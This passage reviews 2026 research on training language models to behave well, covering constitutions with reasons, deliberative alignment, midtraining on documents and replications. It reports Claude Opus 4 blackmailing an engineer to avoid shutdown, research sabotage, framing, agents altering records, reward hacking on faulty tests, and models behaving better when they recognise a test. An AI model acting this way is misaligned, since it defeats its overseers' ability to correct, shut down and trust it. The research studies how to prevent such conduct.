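Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, found little benefit from reasons in a similar comparison. They trained copies of gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model, on three constitutions that each told the model to avoid harm, be honest, never game an evaluation, favour America and prefer certain cheeses. The first gave no reasons. The second said the rules applied because the constitution assigned them. The third derived the other four rules from the one about America. For example, it said the model should avoid harm because America's lead in AI depends on the world trusting American AI. The resulting models differed little in honesty, misalignment or ability.

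This doesn't directly contradict the earlier result, because a patriotic argument for honesty is odd, and a better explanation might have had more effect. But it suggests that adding just any reason to a rule achieves little. Khursheed and colleagues trained only one model per constitution, so they could have missed a modest difference.

### Ten thousand refusals and a small improvement

Anthropic had a practical reason to study explanations. In 2025 its researchers found that, in up to 96% of runs of one simulation, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) describes how the company tried to train this behaviour away.

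The researchers first tried training on situations much like the test. They had Claude generate scenarios in which an assistant has a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it, such as sabotaging a competing AI system. They kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant didn't use the unethical method. Fine-tuning Claude Sonnet 4 on these transcripts only reduced its average rate of misconduct on three tests (blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime) from 22% to 15%.

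The researchers then generated new answers to the same kind of scenario, adding an instruction to the system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of a conversation). The most effective instruction was to think carefully about the role of AI, admit uncertainty, act openly and leave final decisions to people. The researchers removed this instruction before training. The assistant resisted the temptation in the new transcripts too, but it explained its ethical reasons more often. Training on these transcripts cut misconduct to about 3%.

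*Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels* used almost the same procedure and got the opposite result. The deleted instruction told the model to pass faulty tests, and training on honest solutions taught it to exploit faulty tests. In both cases, the model seems to have learned the way of thinking that the deleted instruction encouraged, as well as the final decision.

A model trained on scenarios so close to the test might learn to recognise the scenario without behaving any better elsewhere. Kutasov and colleagues therefore built a "difficult advice" set, in which the user faces the dilemma and the assistant only gives advice. In one example, a security engineer at a power grid asks whether automated defences should be able to cut more network capacity without human approval. Claude declines to recommend a threshold. It suggests that operations staff, company leaders and possibly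 regulators should help decide, and that small, reversible measures could be automatic while larger ones need human approval.

| Training data for Claude Sonnet 4 | Average misconduct |
|---|---|
| No extra training | 22% |
| Refusals of similar temptations, 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Refusals with ethical reasons, about 30 million tokens | 3% |
| Refusals with ethical reasons, about 85 million tokens | 1% |
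| Difficult advice, 3 million tokens | 1% |

The advice set worked as well as a set 28 times its size, although none of the advice conversations tempted the assistant itself. The model trained on advice also did best on an older version of Anthropic's automated alignment assessment, which covers a wider range of misbehaviour. Training on scenarios close to the test did not improve results on that assessment. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model trained on such scenarios, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test but misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5.

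*Teaching Claude why*, Anthropic's shorter account, reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has achieved a perfect score on the blackmail test. This is weak evidence that Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 behave well elsewhere, because they were the two released models trained on similar scenarios. In the original study of agentic misalignment, Anthropic found that Claude misbehaved less when it stated that it was being tested, so a good score may partly reflect that a model recognised the test. A follow-up study on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog looked for other failures in simulated work and found agents that altered records, hid a code change or mislabelled a transcript.

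### Reasoning about the rules before answering

OpenAI's alternative puts the reasons into the model's private reasoning. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) explains that earlier methods used written safety policies only to decide which answers were good. The model saw the answers but not the policies, and had to work out the standard from many examples. In deliberative alignment, the model learns the text of the policies as well as how to apply them:

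1. Developers first train a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data.
2. They give it prompts together with the relevant safety policy, and it writes its reasoning and an answer.
3. A second model, which can read the policy, filters the results.
4. The developers delete the policy from the prompts and fine-tune the model on both the reasoning and the answers.
5. They continue with reinforcement learning, in which the second model scores the answers against the policy.

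The trained model can then recall a policy that is no longer in its prompt. In OpenAI's example, a user uses a simple cipher to ask for a payment method the police can't trace. The model o1 decodes the message, recalls the rule against helping people break the law, recognises the cipher as a trick and refuses.

OpenAI reports that o1 resisted attempts to get around its safety rules better than GPT-4o and two competitors' models, while refusing fewer harmless requests. These models differ in much more than their safety training, so the comparison doesn't show how much the policies contributed. Li and colleagues' baseline, "examples with written reasoning", is modelled on the fine-tuning stage of this method and omits the reinforcement learning, so their results show that documents can improve on that stage but not on the full method.

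*Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) uses the approach to transfer safe reasoning from strong models to weaker ones, and attributes the unsafe behaviour that remains after training to the weaker model's original habits.

### Reasons or better data?

Kutasov and colleagues conclude that the reasons for an action matter more in training than the action itself. Their experiments only partly support this, because several things changed at once. The transcripts with ethical reasons may also have been clearer, more careful or more varied than the plain refusals. The number of transcripts does not explain the results, which were similar when every set had exactly 8,000.

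The researchers left out one step of the advice set's production at a time and found that the wording of the answers mattered a lot. In the full process, Claude wrote each user's question, revised it to sound more natural, answered it under a system prompt that told it to follow the constitution, and then rewrote the answer with the relevant part of the constitution in view. Not revising the questions raised misconduct from about 1% to 2%, a difference within the margin of error. Not rewriting the answers raised it to 19%, nearly as high as with no extra training.

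This is strong evidence that answer quality matters, but less clear evidence that the reasons do. Advice on a dilemma normally includes reasons, and the original answers were already written under an instruction to follow the constitution, so the presence of reasons was probably not the main difference between the two versions. A cleaner experiment would keep each answer's decision, length and style the same and replace only the reasons with equally well-written but irrelevant ones.

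More varied training data also helped, even without added reasons. Most of Anthropic's safety training had used ordinary conversations, whereas the blackmail test involved an agent with tools. Kutasov and colleagues added tool descriptions and more varied system prompts to some of the conversations used for reinforcement learning. The user's requests stayed the same, and the tools were never useful for answering them. Even so, misconduct on the agentic tests fell faster than with the simple conversations alone.

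Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI found a similar spread of good behaviour in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (2026). They used reinforcement learning on realistic scenarios that targeted beneficial traits, and scores improved on dozens of benchmarks, including some in areas the training didn't cover. Broad improvement is therefore possible without midtraining on a specification. But these results don't separate the effect of reasons from the effect of variety either, because a model can work out its own reasons during reinforcement learning.

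### Documents about the assistant

Kutasov and colleagues also trained on documents. They believe that Claude misbehaved in the blackmail test because its safety training didn't cover such situations, so it fell back on what it had learned in pretraining, including science fiction about dangerous machines. One piece of evidence is that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often in one scenario when the AI in it had a name other than Claude.

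The researchers generated articles, podcast transcripts and other texts about Claude's constitution, along with stories about AI characters who behave well. None of the stories concerned blackmail or similar temptations. Training on a large collection of these texts reduced the model's blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The model learned facts about the constitution better from documents than from conversations with the same content. The researchers suggest this is because models learn facts from documents in pretraining, whereas training on conversations in which an assistant states new facts may teach a model to make things up.

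The benefit lasted through reinforcement learning, but the reinforcement learning tasks rewarded harmless behaviour, so they encouraged the same kind of behaviour as the documents.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) reports a less encouraging result. The researchers took a model about the size of o4-mini and trained one copy on 230,000 documents about AI systems that behave well, another on the same number about systems that behave badly, and a third on neither. All three then went through reasoning training, with no safety training. On multiple-choice questions similar to the documents, the copy trained on good behavior did best and the copy trained on bad behavior did worst, as expected. On more realistic conversations, the two copies trained on documents did about equally well, and at least as well as the third. On agentic tasks, the three averages did not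 differ significantly.

If models simply imitate the AI systems they read about, the documents about bad behaviour should have made the model worse. OpenAI suggests that either set may have made the subject more prominent, which could help a model learn good behaviour later. One exception was a blackmail test, where the copy that had read about good behaviour did better. The experiment also didn't include a specification written for the model or examples of following it, which Li and colleagues combined. It is therefore evidence against relying only on stories about good AI systems, but not against using documents to explain examples.

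### Repeating the experiments

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, repeated both of Li and colleagues' main experiments. They re-measured the released models in the email test and found misconduct rates of 3.3% for Qwen2.5 and 10.7% for Qwen3, close to the original 5% and 7%. When they repeated the fine-tuning, starting from the released midtrained models, they got 6% and 10.9%. They did not repeat the document stage.

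The cheese result was less consistent. Baines and colleagues tried it on six models and asked whether the documents and examples achieved more together than the sum of their separate effects. If $T$ measures how strongly a model shows a value, the extra effect of combining them is

$$I=T_{\text{both}}-T_{\text{documents}}-T_{\text{examples}}+T_{\text{neither}}.$$

Suppose a model shows a value 30% of the time with neither kind of training, 50% after the documents alone, 35% after the examples alone and 60% after both. Then $I$ is $60-50-35+30=5$ percentage points. The documents alone account for 20 points of the 30-point increase, the examples alone for 5, and the combination for the remaining 5.

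Across six models and two values, $I$ was clearly positive in six of the twelve cases, marginally positive in one and not significant in the other five. The Llama model showed the extra effect for pro-American values but not for affordability. In three models, the documents about America had a stronger effect without the cheese conversations than with them. Baines and colleagues didn't have all the original data and ran each condition once, so differences in method may partly explain their failures. But the original result evidently doesn't hold reliably across models.

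In a larger version of the experiment, a model assigns trading crews to voyages. Some models read documents about dispatchers who always choose the cheapest crew. Others read about dispatchers who follow a charter, which ranks crews by skill, recent workload and similar criteria but never mentions cost. All the models then trained on 8,192 examples in which both approaches select the same crew. As in the cheese experiment, the documents usually determined which approach a model followed when the two later disagreed. A large model that had read about the charter followed it 90% of the time, and one that had read about choosing the cheapest crew did so 92% of the time.

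### When the examples disagree with the documents

Baines and colleagues then replaced 164 of the 8,192 examples (2%) with cases in which the cheapest crew was the right answer but following the charter would have meant choosing another. The model that had been trained on roughly 47,600 documents about the charter, four times each, now followed it only 13% of the time.

This is less surprising than it sounds, even though only 2% of the examples conflict with the charter. A dispatcher who cares only about profit would give the demonstrated answer in all 8,192 examples, while one who follows the charter would give it in 8,028. No example favours the charter. Suppose that a charter-follower would mistakenly pick the cheapest crew one time in ten when the charter forbids it. Each of the 164 conflicting examples then multiplies the odds in favour of profit by ten, and no plausible amount of midtraining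 could outweigh that. Midtraining can settle which explanation a learner adopts when several fit the examples equally well, but a learner that fits its examples will move towards an explanation that fits all of them over one that doesn't.

The email experiment is a fairer test of occasional mistakes because most of its examples clearly favour good behaviour. When Baines and colleagues reversed 2% of the answers, misconduct in the Qwen2.5 model rose from 6% to 31% with the documents and reached 65% without them. The documents therefore offered considerable protection, but when a fifth of the answers were reversed, the model that had read them misbehaved 67% of the time, as often as before any of this training. Li and colleagues had seen a flatter curve, but Baines and colleagues point out that it started at about 50% misconduct, although the same condition gave 5% in the main experiment. The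 high starting rate left little room for an increase.

Documents were also a weak substitute for examples that developers couldn't supply. In another experiment, the fine-tuning examples demonstrated only five of the charter's seven clauses. The documents raised compliance with the other two from 19% to 53% in one model and from 26% to 37% in another. The gain was smaller when the documents described those two clauses but included no worked cases. This matters because developers hope explanations will cover situations nobody has thought to demonstrate.

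A reward can work against the stated principles too. Khursheed and colleagues trained versions of gpt-oss-20b on constitutions, then rewarded them for answering harmful requests rewritten as maths problems. Halfway through the reward training, these models gave harmful answers to 60% of new requests of this kind, compared with 82% for the original model given the same reward training. By the end, the rates were about the same. A model whose constitution lacked the rule against harm learned about as slowly as the others, so the delay was not due specifically to that rule.

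The constitution had a clearer effect on the models' reasoning. They argued that their rules didn't apply in 92% of their harmful answers, compared with 34% for the original model. One argued, for example, that a shiv is "just a small weapon". Models that had learned reasons for their rules made such arguments about as often as models that had learned only the rules. Li and colleagues had found that explanations make these arguments less common, but nothing in their models' training rewarded such arguments.

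Some of the good behaviour remained in other settings. Khursheed and colleagues separately rewarded the models for cheating on programming tasks. Afterwards, those with a constitution still cheated about half as often as the original model on short written tasks. Kutasov and colleagues don't claim their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewards cheating, and they say developers also need rewards that agree with the constitution.

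### Reciting a principle and acting on it

A model could also learn to recite its constitution without following it. Kutasov and colleagues checked for this and found that models that recalled facts about the constitution more accurately also gave better answers to open questions about values and blackmailed less often. But models that had read more documents tended to do better on all three measures, so the correlation doesn't show that understanding the principles changed the behaviour. They also found that models gave different answers to "what does Claude think?" and "what do you think?". The difference persisted in Claude Opus 4.5, which suggests that a model can know what Claude is supposed to believe without fully adopting those beliefs.

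In Baines and colleagues' experiment, what the models said about the charter did not predict how often they followed it. The model that followed the charter 90% of the time and the one that followed it 13% of the time knew its clauses about equally well and were about equally likely to say they preferred rules to profit. Some models trained with reinforcement learning even quoted the charter in their private reasoning before choosing the cheapest crew.

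Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, found a similar gap when they tried to prevent emergent misalignment. They trained Llama-3.3-70B on about 56,000 documents that presented exploiting faulty tests as acceptable because it helps developers find and fix the faults. The model adopted this view and defended it in debates. The researchers then rewarded it for exploiting tests. If the model had really come to regard the practice as harmless, the reward should not have made it worse in other ways, but its misalignment scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across training runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models not trained on the documents. Inoculation prompting with the same justification did prevent the problem.

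Documents could still influence what the model learned later when they had no existing association to overcome. Jose and Stastny trained another copy on documents that linked exploiting tests with judging actions by their consequences. After this copy learned to exploit tests, it cited consequences much more often when explaining its ethical judgements. They conclude that documents can add an association between two traits more easily than they can override one from pretraining. This would also explain why the cheese experiment could work, since few people associate cream cheese with patriotism. Jose and Stastny tested only one model, and more or better documents might also override an existing association.

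*Self-CTRL* (2026) directly rewards a model when its stated rules and its behaviour agree. The researchers trained on 756 requests from eight categories, and consistency also improved in two held-out categories. But the reward doesn't depend on whether the rules are good, so a model that says it refuses every request and then does so would count as consistent.
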